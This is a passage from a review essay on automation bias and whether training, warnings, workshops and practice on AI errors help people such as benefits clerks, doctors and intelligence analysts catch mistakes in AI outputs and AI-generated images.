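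These results seem to contradict the 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Manzey also ran the Berlin experiments, so he almost certainly knew about the evidence from 2008 when he co-wrote the review.

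Much of the conflict disappears if "prevent" means "eliminate". No training in these experiments eliminated commission errors, and students still followed 43% of wrong instructions after Skitka's most successful briefing. "Simple practice" also fairly describes working with an aid that functions properly. Such practice gives people no reason to check the aid, unlike practice with one that fails. The result with 88 students, published after the review, is hard to reconcile with any stronger reading, on which training would be useless. A fall from 20% to 5% would matter a great deal in a benefits office.

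The remaining reason for pessimism is doubt about whether the improvement extends to other kinds of failure and how long it lasts. In the Berlin experiments, people met the final failure within hours of the lesson. In *Experience of automation failures in training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated plant, with an aid that either was fully reliable, tended to miss faults or tended to misdiagnose them. A week later, all of them worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways.

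The groups' different training had left them with different levels of trust, but those differences vanished during the test session. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. This again suggests that people learn about the failure they have practised and little else. Practising only one type of failure may also do harm, because someone who has learned to watch for missed faults may take an alarm as a sign that the aid is working. Sauer and colleagues did not show that this caused the bias, but course designers would do well to include every common type of failure, as Bahner and colleagues recommend.

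For a checker of AI text, that would mean practising on omitted facts, invented facts, wrong rules and wrong dates. A diagnostic aid makes fewer kinds of error, since it can only miss a fault, misidentify it or raise a false alarm. Researchers have since tried practice on the errors of generative AI, with mixed materials and much shorter sessions.

The participants in Berlin also differed from many of the people who take AI courses. They were engineering students who had spent hours learning to run the plant by hand, and in the larger experiment they had passed a test of it. They could already do the aid's job when they started using it. So seeing the aid fail helped people who already knew the subject, at least within the simulation. It may not help subject novices, such as a clerk who doesn't know the benefit rules. Manzey and colleagues also warn that habits which develop over months or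 years in real work had to develop within a few hours in their laboratory.

### Patriot and AEGIS

Evidence from real operations is scarcer and harder to interpret. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles, help to identify them and can fire with little human involvement. The paper uses them as an example of how training, processes and policies influence automation bias, and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

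During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. The Navy has generally kept the crews of its AEGIS air-defense system more closely involved in decisions to fire. This difference suggests but does not establish that the Army's training caused the accidents and that the Navy's would have prevented them.

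Comparing the Army's Patriot crews with the Navy's AEGIS crews can't show how much training affected their safety records, because there were few accidents and the crews differed in many other ways. Patriot crews may have only seconds to respond to a ballistic missile, which is a good reason to automate, and they were working under a sky full of friendly aircraft. The two services also differ in how they select crews, how long people stay in the job and who may give the order to fire. The Navy has had a serious accident too. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an AEGIS ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members under pressure misread the information and reported that it was descending, so close human involvement did not prevent the error.

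Even a comparison of two cases, Patriot and AEGIS, can show that technology alone does not determine how people supervise it. The task force's finding about Patriot also shows that training can make supervision worse. Crews who learn that a system is nearly always right, and practise accepting its decisions quickly, have been trained to over-rely on it. An office course that mainly demonstrates what an AI tool does well could have a similar effect.

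## Experiments that teach or warn people about AI's limits

The Berlin students learned from watching an aid fail, but most AI training only tells people that an AI can fail. This training ranges from one line under a chatbot's text box to 20 hours of teaching. Researchers have tested both extremes, and several options in between, on people using AI to solve puzzles, sort medical images and diagnose patients. The results conflict. In one series of experiments, a warning nearly halved the share of wrong recommendations that people followed, but it made almost no difference in a repeat experiment.

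### A four-minute text

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a text like one an employer might send to new users. The participants were 36 students in their last year of secondary school in Estonia. The study randomly assigned 19 of them to read the full text, which explained how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave tips for using it. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The other 17 read only the introduction, which described what ChatGPT is and what it does well.

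All the students then tried eight maths puzzles. Each puzzle appeared above a screenshot of ChatGPT's worked answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for four. Students who rejected ChatGPT's answer chose from four others.

Students who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. On average, each of them rejected about 0.3 more wrong answers and 0.7 more right answers than a student in the control group.

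If a rejected wrong answer counts as a hit and a rejected right answer as a false alarm, the control group has a d′ of about 0.73 and a threshold c of 0.51, compared with 0.37 and 0.15 for students who read the full text. On these figures, the text made students more suspicious (lower c) and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (lower d′). However, a d′ calculated from group averages can differ from the average of the students' own d′ values, and each student saw only four answers of each kind. With 36 students, the drop in d′ is suggestive at best, while the increase in rejected right answers is better supported.

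Students needed no special knowledge to spot some of ChatGPT's mistakes. In one puzzle, four people were 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, but ChatGPT's working gave one of them an age of 6. Twenty-one of the 36 students accepted its answer. In another, it calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 students accepted that.

Even when students rejected a wrong answer, they usually failed to find the right one. They chose it in only 22 of 69 cases, or 32%, when guessing among the four options would have produced 25%. Many of them apparently doubted ChatGPT but could not solve the puzzle themselves.

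Reading the full text did not make students take longer over their decisions. Students who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so advice to slow down might have changed which kind of mistakes they made more than how many. Students who read the full text still said they felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

Puppart and Aru contrast their result with two earlier ones. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin found that a short text warning people that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data reduced over-reliance. In *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI* (2023), Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students. The second result is more encouraging, because making people more suspicious of AI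 cannot by itself reduce both. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the simulated AI of earlier experiments differently from ChatGPT, which many of them already use.

### One-line warnings

A warning can be much shorter than a text and still change what people do. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, the psychologists Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 university students to imagine that they were doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled 60 pictures as positive or negative and got ten of them wrong, always those with 40% dark cells and 60% light. The students then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

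Before they began, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. While the AI was on, students told "20% wrong" misclassified 13% of the pictures that it got wrong, compared with 20% for those told "80% correct" and 29% for those told nothing. Only the "20% wrong" group and the group told nothing differed reliably. That difference appeared in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, by which time the uninformed students were following the AI more.

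Knowing the AI's error rate more accurately does not seem to explain the benefit. When Vicente and Matute later asked for estimates, the uninformed students guessed 22% on average, closest to the true rate of 17%. Students told "20% wrong" guessed 27%, and those told "80% correct" guessed 35%. The uninformed students knew roughly how often the AI failed and still followed it most, much like the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

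A second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. People who read the warning misclassified 17% of the pictures that the AI got wrong, while those who did not read it misclassified about 30%. Both groups rejected only 1% to 2% of the AI's correct recommendations. The warning therefore helped people tell good advice from bad, at least on this task.

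The third experiment repeated the second with new participants, and most of the benefit disappeared. Warned participants misclassified 32% of the pictures that the AI got wrong, and unwarned participants 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The warning reduced these errors by about eight percentage points on average across the two experiments, weighted by the number of participants. That would be a worthwhile gain from a two-sentence warning, but the results are too inconsistent for an employer to count on it.

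Another 78 people in the third experiment worked without the AI and misclassified only 4% of the same pictures. The people who saw the AI's advice after reading the warning still made about eight times as many errors on those pictures.

Vicente and Matute also argue that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's bias. After the AI was switched off, warned participants misclassified 15% of the kind of pictures it had got wrong, compared with 24% for unwarned participants and 6% for people who had never had the AI. Only the unwarned group did reliably worse than the group without AI. But showing that the warning worked would require a reliable difference between the warned and unwarned groups, which the experiment did not find.

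### General and specific warnings

Other general warnings have had little effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer to customers, patients and staff. It found that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

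In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no significant difference to how often medical students took ChatGPT's advice on a diagnosis. Spearing and colleagues tried discrediting AI as a source before people read AI-written misinformation. People's general trust in AI fell, but the false claims influenced their reasoning just as much.

Researchers have interpreted the evidence on permanent disclaimers differently. Bo and colleagues tested a permanent disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people who received advice from a language model on logic and estimation problems. Blanchard and colleagues report that over-reliance fell in some conditions, but that people generally became no better at deciding when to rely on the advice. Some grew more confident after deciding badly. Puppart and Aru, however, describe the same experiment as evidence that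 disclaimers reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

These effects may be weak partly because a warning addresses only the first step in the process. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and changing a decision as a result. A person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. Most of the studies in their review recorded only the final decision, so it is often unclear at which step a warning failed. The benefits clerk may have ignored the warning, or taken it seriously but opened the wrong page of the case file.

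Information about where an AI tends to fail seems more useful. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, described in the same review, people who read descriptions of an AI's typical failures detected more errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, people could adjust an AI's numerical predictions. They made similar adjustments in all cases, although they should have adjusted more when a case was unlike those the AI had learned from. An alert on the unusual cases brought their predictions an average of 35% closer to the best possible ones.

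The warning "the tool often gets deadlines wrong when a claim has been reopened" (an invented example) would help the clerk focus on a few letters. "AI can make mistakes" would be less useful because it applies equally to all of them. But somebody has to test the tool on the office's own cases to learn where it fails, and a general course bought from outside is unlikely to include such testing.

### A two-hour workshop

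The workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) taught 76 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 how language models work and why a fluent answer may be wrong. In small groups, the pupils then predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

Two days later, these pupils and 40 others who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The workshop had used other subjects, so the test involved some transfer, but both were exercises in questioning a chatbot.

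Trained pupils accepted fewer of the poor prompts than untrained pupils did (52% compared with 67%) and nearly as many of the good ones (74% compared with 79%). When they accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question more often (59% of the time compared with 28%). Their final answers also scored higher, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. Untrained pupils tended to get worse answers when they replaced a good prompt with their own, but trained pupils did not.

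Clerc and colleagues calculated a d′ of 0.53 for the trained pupils and 0.28 for the others, a difference that may be due to chance. This d′ measures how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones, so it cannot be compared with the figures for the Estonian students, who judged answers. The trained pupils' judgments of the chatbot's answers followed the quality of the prompt more closely than the other pupils' did. Clerc and colleagues did not collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they could not tell whether a pupil had caught a particular error.

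The school timetable, rather than random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop, and the trained pupils may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Still, the change in follow-up questions was large and was still present two days later. The result is promising for people who question a chatbot themselves, but less relevant to a clerk who receives a finished letter.

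### Twenty hours for doctors

The longest course in these experiments lasted 20 hours and taught doctors in Pakistan what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors who had completed it for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The training included hands-on practice with a language model, which the study's entry rules required, according to FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*.

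The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual sources, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), says that doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final choice and the next steps they proposed.

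Doctors who saw the planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The doctors who saw the errors also chose the right leading diagnosis less often, in 76% of cases compared with 91%. Only three of their six cases contained planted errors, so if the errors did not affect their work on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors may have been about 28 points.

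The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead trained professionals working in their own field. It cannot show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or they might have lost 30.

The gap also includes the benefit of good advice, because the doctors in the comparison group had correct recommendations for all six cases, which presumably raised their scores. A doctor who ignored ChatGPT completely would have avoided every planted error and might still have scored below that group. The trial would have needed a group without AI to separate this benefit from the harm of bad advice.

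*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a companion trial also in Pakistan, did include such a group. All its doctors had received AI training, and 58 completed the trial. Those who could use a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional sources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so even after training they did not make full use of its advice.

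In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a language model barely helped 50 physicians, who scored 76% with it and 74% without. Training might explain why the doctors in Pakistan gained so much more, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that it does. But the physicians in the 2024 trial scored much higher without AI than the doctors in Pakistan did, so they had less to gain. Only a trial that gives the same model to trained and untrained doctors could isolate the effect of the course.

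Room for improvement also mattered among medical students. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 of them, mostly those who had done badly at first, and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They had noticed its influence, but apparently could not tell whether it was helping. As in the trial with planted errors, everyone received the training, so nobody knows how many would have got worse without it.

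Doctors trained to use AI can still benefit from more specific help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with 72 such physicians, who all saw ChatGPT recommendations with errors planted in three of six cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a coloured rating of each recommendation by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Their training had evidently not taught the doctors to judge the recommendations as well without this help.

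### Can learning about AI make people overconfident?

A course that mainly teaches people how to get more out of AI could make them more likely to over-rely on it. An early hint came from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those who had GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it.

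The difference between the two groups that used GPT-4 is suggestive, but it could be due to chance. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well solve the problem. It still matters that a lesson in prompting teaches people to use the tool, while the consultants needed to recognise when to distrust it. The French workshop combined lessons in prompting with practice in judging the answers.

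Surveys of what people already know about AI give mixed results. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Puppart and Aru cite the study as evidence that people who know more about AI rely on it better, with less over- and under-reliance. But if knowledge causes the pattern Horowitz and Kahn found, brief training could move complete beginners into the range where over-reliance is greatest.

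In a study by Jacobs and colleagues, which Puppart and Aru also cite, clinicians who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. Such a match is not necessarily a mistake, since the recommendation may be right.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), by Fernandes and colleagues, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 problems from the American law-school admission test and then estimated their scores. On average, they overestimated their scores by about four points. People with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. A checker who overestimates their performance in this way may stop checking too soon, although the study did not measure checking itself.

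None of these three studies assigned people to learn about AI. People who know a lot about it may also differ from others in education, age or confidence, and their knowledge often comes from years of use. The results are a reason to measure overconfidence after a course, but they do not show that courses cause it.

### Why the results differ

Only some of these experiments compared trained or warned people with people who received less information or none. The table shows those that measured both kinds of mistake. The trained or warned group comes first in each pair of figures.

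| Study | Training | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Time of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text, about 4 minutes | 49% v 56% | 37% v 19% | Same session |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% v 29% | 1–2% in both groups | Same session |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 2 | General warning | 17% v 30% | 1–2% in both groups | Same session |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 3 | General warning | 32% v 35% | About 1% in both groups | Same session |
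| Clerc and colleagues | Workshop, 2 hours | 52% v 67% (poor prompts) | 26% v 21% (good prompts) | Two days later |

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast between the Estonian and Spanish results. A warning about AI encourages people to rely more on their own judgement, which helps only if their judgement is good. In the tissue task, people working alone got 96% of the critical pictures right, so those who doubted the AI could usually look again and see the answer. The Estonian students rarely found the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. This fits the prediction from research on transfer that general AI courses do little to help people catch errors that require subject knowledge to spot. But the task cannot be the whole explanation, because the same warning on the same tissue task worked much better in one experiment than in the next.

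The AI in these experiments also made more mistakes than an office would tolerate for long. ChatGPT got about half of the Estonian puzzles wrong, and the simulated AI got about one picture in six wrong. Suppose instead that 5% of outputs are wrong, and that people reject correct and incorrect outputs at the same rates as the Estonian students did. In every 1,000 outputs, those who had read the full text would catch about four more errors than the control group and reject about 168 more correct outputs. Real checkers would probably reject far fewer outputs of both kinds, since people flag less when errors are rare.

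The studies also used different measures. Puppart and Aru's text looks mildly helpful if we count only the wrong answers people accepted. The doctors' scores combine several parts of a diagnosis, and the French study's d′ concerns prompts. Neither is a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for wrong outputs, so a single average across these studies would mean little.

The evidence is most limited on how long any benefit lasts. In the third tissue experiment, where the entire session took about 13 minutes, people followed more of the AI's wrong recommendations in the second half of the AI-assisted phase than in the first, whether or not they had read the warning. The French pupils had to remember their workshop for two days, but a clerk who approves letters would need to remember a course for months.

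## Experiments that give people practice on AI errors

Some researchers have gone beyond warning people that an AI makes mistakes, either by showing them dozens of AI errors or by teaching them where one particular system fails. In many of these experiments, people judge whether each picture is a photograph or AI-generated. A hit means calling an AI-generated picture fake, and a false alarm means calling a real photograph fake.

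### Half an hour for intelligence analysts

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 analysts who worked for the US government and came across AI-generated media in their jobs. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute presentation and then judged 40 more. They spent an average of 27 seconds on each image.

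The presentation showed 50 AI images and seven real ones. It covered five kinds of flaw: impossible anatomy, an overly polished style, objects that could not work, shadows or reflections that break the laws of physics, and scenes that make no cultural or historical sense. The real images also had flaws, such as damage from file compression, to teach the analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is fake.

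Kamali and colleagues split the test images into two sets, A and B. One group of analysts judged set A before the presentation and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. With this counterbalanced design, if set A is easier, the first group will seem to improve too little and the second too much, but averaging the two groups' changes removes the distortion.

The paper reports that accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72% (plausible range 2.7 to 15.4 points). Most of the reported gain came from real images, where accuracy rose 14.2 points (plausible range 0.7 to 27.7). The reported gain on AI images was only 4 points, which could be due to chance. A larger gain on real images would be unusual and welcome, because the usual worry is that such training leads people to call everything fake.

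These figures mainly reflect the difference in difficulty between the two sets of images, not the effect of the training. They come from a term in the statistical model that subtracts one group's change from the other's. Both groups attended the presentation, so any effect it had on both cancels out, while the difference in difficulty is counted twice. The same calculation gives an impossible gain of 39.8 points on portraits. Analysts had already judged those correctly 69.3% of the time, so their accuracy would have had to reach 109%.

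The published coefficients also give each group's average scores, which show what happened more directly.

| | Set A first | Set B first | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images judged correctly | 72% → 73% | 68% → 78% | about +5.5 points |
| Real images judged correctly | 67% → 63% | 61% → 71% | about +3 points |
| AI images judged correctly | 78% → 84% | 77% → 87% | about +8 points |

The training still seems to have worked, but the gain was smaller than the paper reports and came more from catching fakes than from recognising photographs. A separate analysis in the paper, which does average the two groups, supports this. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Their threshold for calling an image fake fell slightly, but that change could be due to chance. So they became better at telling fakes from photographs, not just more suspicious.

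That is a good result for half an hour, although the analysts took the second test immediately afterwards and nobody tested them again later. No group took both tests without the presentation, so practice may also explain some of the gain. The AI images came from 2024 versions of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly.

### Earlier lessons in spotting fakes

Kamali and colleagues contrast their result with that of *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (Chen, Seo and colleagues, 2025). In that experiment, 237 American adults learned about typical flaws in AI faces, saw how real faces combine into a fake one, or did both. After one lesson, they caught 71% of the fakes instead of 52%, but they also called 41% of the real faces fake instead of 36%.

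The lesson made people more suspicious, but also somewhat more skilled. The hit rate rose much more than the false-alarm rate, and d′ calculated from these averages roughly doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8. A second lesson brought no further benefit. Hits stayed at 70%, and false alarms rose slightly to 43%.

The worst side effect appeared in people who started out well and then studied only flaws. They judged 76% of real faces correctly before training, 62% after the first lesson and 54% after the second. Their lessons contained no real faces, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this taught them to see flaws everywhere. The analysis was exploratory, but the result is a good reason not to train benefits clerks only on bad letters.

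Five minutes of training can help people detect AI-generated faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), people saw a few flawed AI faces, judged ten practice faces with feedback and then looked at the flawed faces again. Untrained people with ordinary face-recognition skills caught about 31% of the fakes, while trained people caught 51%, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025). The trained and untrained people were separate samples, which weakens the comparison. Kamali and colleagues also say that this kind of training made people misjudge more real faces.

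Another experiment by Gray and colleagues shows that suspicion does not fully explain the benefit of training. Participants saw two faces side by side and had to choose the fake one, and trained people did better than untrained ones. General suspicion could not have helped them, because they could not choose both faces.

Written advice has a mixed record. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Bray and colleagues as evidence that text-only checklists do not work. But according to Gray and colleagues, one of the experiment's three lessons consisted of labelled fakes, not text. The trained groups were about 60% accurate and the untrained group 51%, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the training helped.

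### Five lessons compared

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of teaching methods. The researchers randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to none, then showed them 15 images, ten of them fake. Two weeks later, about three-quarters of the participants judged 15 new images. The researchers then repeated the whole experiment with 600 other people. In each cell below, the first figure is from the main study and the second is from the repeat.

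| Lesson | Fakes caught straight away | Real images called fake straight away | Fakes caught two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% / 68% | 16% / 17% | 64% / 69% |
| Written tips | 69% / 80% | 17% / 22% | 68% / 76% |
| Tips with example pictures | 74% / 81% | 20% / 17% | 68% / 78% |
| Spot-the-error game | 66% / 78% | 19% / 25% | 62% / 75% |
| Ten tries with feedback, no tips | 60% / 69% | 16% / 15% | 64% / 75% |
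| How AI makes images | 64% / 72% | 16% / 20% | 64% / 69% |

In both studies, the written tips and the tips with pictures reliably increased the number of fakes people caught straight away. The game did so only in the repeat study, where its players also called a quarter of the real images fake. Their d′, a measure of how well people tell fake images from real ones, was 1.43 when calculated from the averages, no better than the 1.45 for people who had no lesson.

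Explaining how AI makes images had no reliable effect. This raises doubts about AI literacy courses. A clerk may learn how a language model predicts the next word and still be no better at finding a wrong date.

Feedback without tips did not help straight away either. Ten tries may be too few, but Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people got feedback on each of 128 faces and still did not improve. People seem to need someone to point out what to look for. Example pictures let them see what a tip, such as one about shadows, is describing.

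Geissler and colleagues' tests of whether their lessons made people doubt real images were mostly inconclusive, so their conclusion that the lessons had no such effect is too strong. After the picture lesson in the main study, for example, accuracy on real images could plausibly have fallen by as much as nine points.

### Two or three weeks later

In the main study, none of the lessons had a reliable effect after two weeks. People who had seen the tips with pictures led untrained people by only about 5 points, down from about 13. In the repeat, they still caught more fakes than untrained people did (78% compared with 69%), but their lead had shrunk from about 13 points to 9. The benefit seems to have faded but not disappeared, and a manager who tested staff only on the day of the lesson would have overestimated it.

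A surprise test after 20 days gave a more encouraging result for DISCERN-AI, a 15-to-20-minute lesson described in the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). The preprint, *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, covers four experiments with 661 people. The lesson teaches people that well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces are more often AI and memorable ones are more often human, the opposite of what people tend to assume. It also teaches them to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which do not help to distinguish the two. In the project's planned exercises, people see a mix of real and AI faces, guess whether each is real, and then learn the answer.

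Untrained people did worse than chance on these faces, and trained people did better than chance. The University of Southampton reports that training led to more hits and fewer false alarms, which means sensitivity improved. It also reports that the training was still effective after 20 days, but not how much of the gain remained.

The tips with pictures and DISCERN-AI differ in length, content and test images, so it is impossible to tell which difference made the effects of DISCERN-AI last longer. Each study used the same kind of test before and after the delay, and neither asked people to catch fakes in their ordinary work during the delay.

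### Teaching where one system fails

People who practice on a large set of errors must work out for themselves when to trust the AI. The alternative is to find out where a system fails and tell them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a largely automatic way to do this. The method is called onboarding, by analogy with the class people take before operating a machine.

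The method starts with cases whose right answers are known. People work on them alone and then with the AI, and the results show where each does better and when people rely on the wrong one. An algorithm then looks for groups of similar cases in which people usually make the wrong choice, either trusting the AI where they would do better alone or ignoring it where it is more accurate.

A language model next describes each group in words. Its first description is often too vague, so the program searches for cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside the group that do not, then prompts the model for a better description. In one example, the first description of a set of road pictures mentioned a highway at night but not that the road was nearly empty, a detail the final version included.

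The last step is to teach these descriptions. A learner tries one case from a group, with the AI's answer on the screen, and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description, the advice to use or ignore the AI in such cases, and the success rates of people and the AI. They can also look through more examples. At the end, they repeat every lesson in which they got the case wrong.

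Mozannar and colleagues tested onboarding on two tasks. In the first, about 50 people in each condition judged whether a blurred road picture contained a traffic light. People scored 78.5% alone, the AI scored 79.0%, and people with the AI but no lessons scored 77.2%. After onboarding, people with the AI scored 82.6%, a reliable improvement of about five points, and spent less time on each picture. People given a simpler course, with practice and feedback but no descriptions, scored 80.4%, which was not reliably better than the score with no lessons.

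The second task used multiple-choice exam questions, with answers and short explanations from GPT-3.5, a long-outdated language model. Onboarding did not improve scores on this task, as people with the AI scored 75.0% without it and 74.4% with it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that there was little left to teach, because GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than people working alone (73% compared with 53%) and its explanations often signaled uncertainty.

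The result is discouraging because the exam questions are closer to office work than the traffic lights are. But everyone in both tasks, including people who had no lessons, first read a card with general information about the AI and its accuracy, so the comparison shows only what the detailed lessons added to that card. It also measures right answers overall, not the share of the AI's mistakes that people caught.

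In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people detect errors, but Mozannar and colleagues point out that the AI systems were simulated and the descriptions were made up. The experiments show that people can use a correct description, but not that an office could produce one for a real system. Leaving people to discover the pattern themselves is not a good substitute, because only half of the participants in an earlier experiment by Mozannar's group described the AI's weak areas accurately. Those who did made better decisions.

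People who see more AI errors may just use the tool less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents among those who had seen one failure, 24 cents among those who had seen three, and 21 cents among those who had seen five.

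If the tool had kept failing at the rates they had seen, that chance would have been worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents. The bids moved in the right direction but by much less than the failure rates did, perhaps because participants also had to write the instructions and doubted their own instructions. Whether the failures had involved easy or hard diagrams made no reliable difference. Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to use the tool, not skill at catching its mistakes, so a drop in bids does not show that anyone would have checked a diagram better. Failures in the Berlin plant simulator did lead operators to check more, but they had gauges to check against.

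### From fake pictures to wrong clauses

A fake picture often contains visible evidence that it is fake, such as a hand with six fingers. Practice might similarly help a clerk notice when a letter contradicts itself, but if the letter gives the same wrong deadline throughout, the clerk has to check the case file to find the error.

Even when the AI output is a picture, checking it sometimes requires information from outside the picture. Kamali and colleagues describe how an AI image of a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster, England, spread online after a small earthquake in December 2025. The rail operator stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, and 32 services ran late. People who were better at spotting AI images might have doubted this one, but only the inspection could confirm that the bridge was safe.

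Geissler and colleagues warn that lessons about images may not carry over to video, sound or text, and that people could feel falsely secure or look for the wrong clues. Their warning fits the older research on transfer and is another reason to train clerks on letters from their own office.

The mix of right and wrong outputs would also have to change. About half of the analysts' test images were fake. If only 50 of 1,000 images were fake and the analysts' average hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, they would catch about 43 of the fakes after training, up from 39, and raise about 314 false alarms, down from 342. Seven out of eight flagged images would still be real. In practice, the low-prevalence effect would probably reduce both hits and false alarms.

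### When the model changes

Lessons about an AI's faults can also go out of date. Teaching people to spot AI-generated images by counting fingers stops being useful once image generators can draw hands correctly. It may even make people more likely to mistake these images for real ones, because the images now pass the test they learned.

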